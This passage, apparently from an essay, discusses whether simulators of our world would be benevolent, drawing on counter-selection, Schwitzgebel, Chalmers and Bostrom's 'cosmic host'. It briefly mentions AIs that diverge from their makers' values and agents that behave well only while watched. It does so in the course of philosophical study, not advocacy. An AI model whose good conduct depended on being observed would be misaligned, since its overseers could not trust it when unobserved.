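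Turchin and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. If kind AIs refuse to simulate a past full of suffering, then the simulations that contain suffering must come from indifferent or evil AIs. The researchers call this counter-selection, and suggest it might lower the probability that we live in a simulation only from 99.999 to 99.9 per cent. The first figure means about 100,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one. If kind AIs would have made 99 per cent of those simulated people but decide not to, about 1,000 remain for every unsimulated person, which gives the second figure.

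How much Facal's argument matters therefore depends on the initial ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. If that ratio had been one to one, the same refusal would have cut the probability that we are simulated from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. In both cases, if we do live in a simulation, the refusal makes it much more probable that our simulator is unkind.

But a kind simulator might still run the simulation if they thought our lives were worth living on the whole. Bostrom points out that we usually think it good that the human race exists, so it isn't clear that creating one would be immoral. Counter-selection removes the simulators who consider our world too painful to make, but leaves those who think something else outweighs the pain.

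Schwitzgebel doubts that our simulators are benevolent. They either cannot prevent the evils of our world or prefer not to. He calls a simulator that cannot prevent them pathetic, and thinks anyone able to build a world could probably adjust it. Giving Hitler a heart attack, for example, would have been a tiny change that nobody would have recognised as a miracle. A simulator that prefers not to prevent them might be an adolescent who enjoys our little wars, a scientist who sees us as laboratory animals, or an artist whose masterpiece requires the Holocaust. Schwitzgebel thinks simulators would owe us benevolence because they are responsible for our existence. Our world would therefore be ethically worse with such a maker than without one, much as a child's death from neglect is worse than a death from an unforeseeable accident.

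A creator might have a less sinister reason not to intervene. A historian who gave Hitler a heart attack would no longer be studying the history she set out to study. She might let it run and still be weakly benevolent, if she regretted every death for the victims' sake.

Chalmers suspects that any creator of our world is "at best morally imperfect", which is close to Schwitzgebel's view, but he differs on how much this matters. The usual defences of God, such as the claim that the good in the world outweighs the evil, work about as well or as badly for a simulator. Since we already know how much suffering there is, he is not sure that learning of an imperfect creator would make things much worse for us. We might worry more that the world could end suddenly, but we would also have more reason to hope for an afterlife.

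### Decent treatment without kindness

Simulators might treat us well even if they don't care about us. Bostrom points out that they could be living in a simulation themselves, as could whoever is simulating them. If nobody can be sure of being at the bottom level of reality, everyone has to consider that someone may reward or punish them for how they behave. Each civilisation that behaved well for this reason would give the others a further reason to do the same. Bostrom speculates that this could lead to a kind of universal ethical rule that everyone follows out of self-interest.

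Nobody knows what a creator's own simulators, if it has any, would reward. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) discusses two views. Bostrom has suggested that an AI with modest goals might behave as it expects its simulators to want, since it would give up little by doing so. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, try to be more entertaining, live more for today and care less about others. Habdank says the right behavior depends on what the simulation is for. For example, a simulator who expected its own simulator to enjoy drama would have a reason to give its creatures more disasters.

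In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers a larger source of norms, which he calls the cosmic host. This is the being or group of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale of existence. Its members might include simulators, civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways, for example if the universe is infinite or if we live in a simulation.

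Its members could come to share norms even if they began with very different values. Advanced minds might develop in similar ways and end up wanting similar things. Bostrom says it is even possible that nearly all AIs that fail to adopt their makers' values diverge from them in the same direction. Or the members might keep their different values and still agree on rules, just as two countries at war may both want someone powerful enough to force them to stop. They might not need to meet if each can predict the others well enough to adjust its behaviour to theirs.

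Such norms could protect us even if no one in charge of our world were benevolent. If one member of the host cares about simulated people, and our simulator wants that member's cooperation, the simulator has a reason to treat us decently. The AI that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagined had a similar reason to treat life on Earth well, because it wanted to impress its future equals. But somebody still has to care about creatures like us, or fear becoming one. Bostrom mentions that influence over the norms might be divided equally among people, or in proportion to the energy each civilisation controls. If it depends on energy, people in a simulation would have almost no say, and the norms might protect only powerful civilisations.

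Whatever the norms are, children still die of cancer. If we live in a simulation, either no effective norm forbids this, or our simulators are breaking one that does, or the norms allow it for the sake of something we can't see, such as a better life afterwards. A simulator that followed the norms only out of fear would also be an unreliable protector, because it would have no reason to keep treating us well if it learned that nobody was watching.
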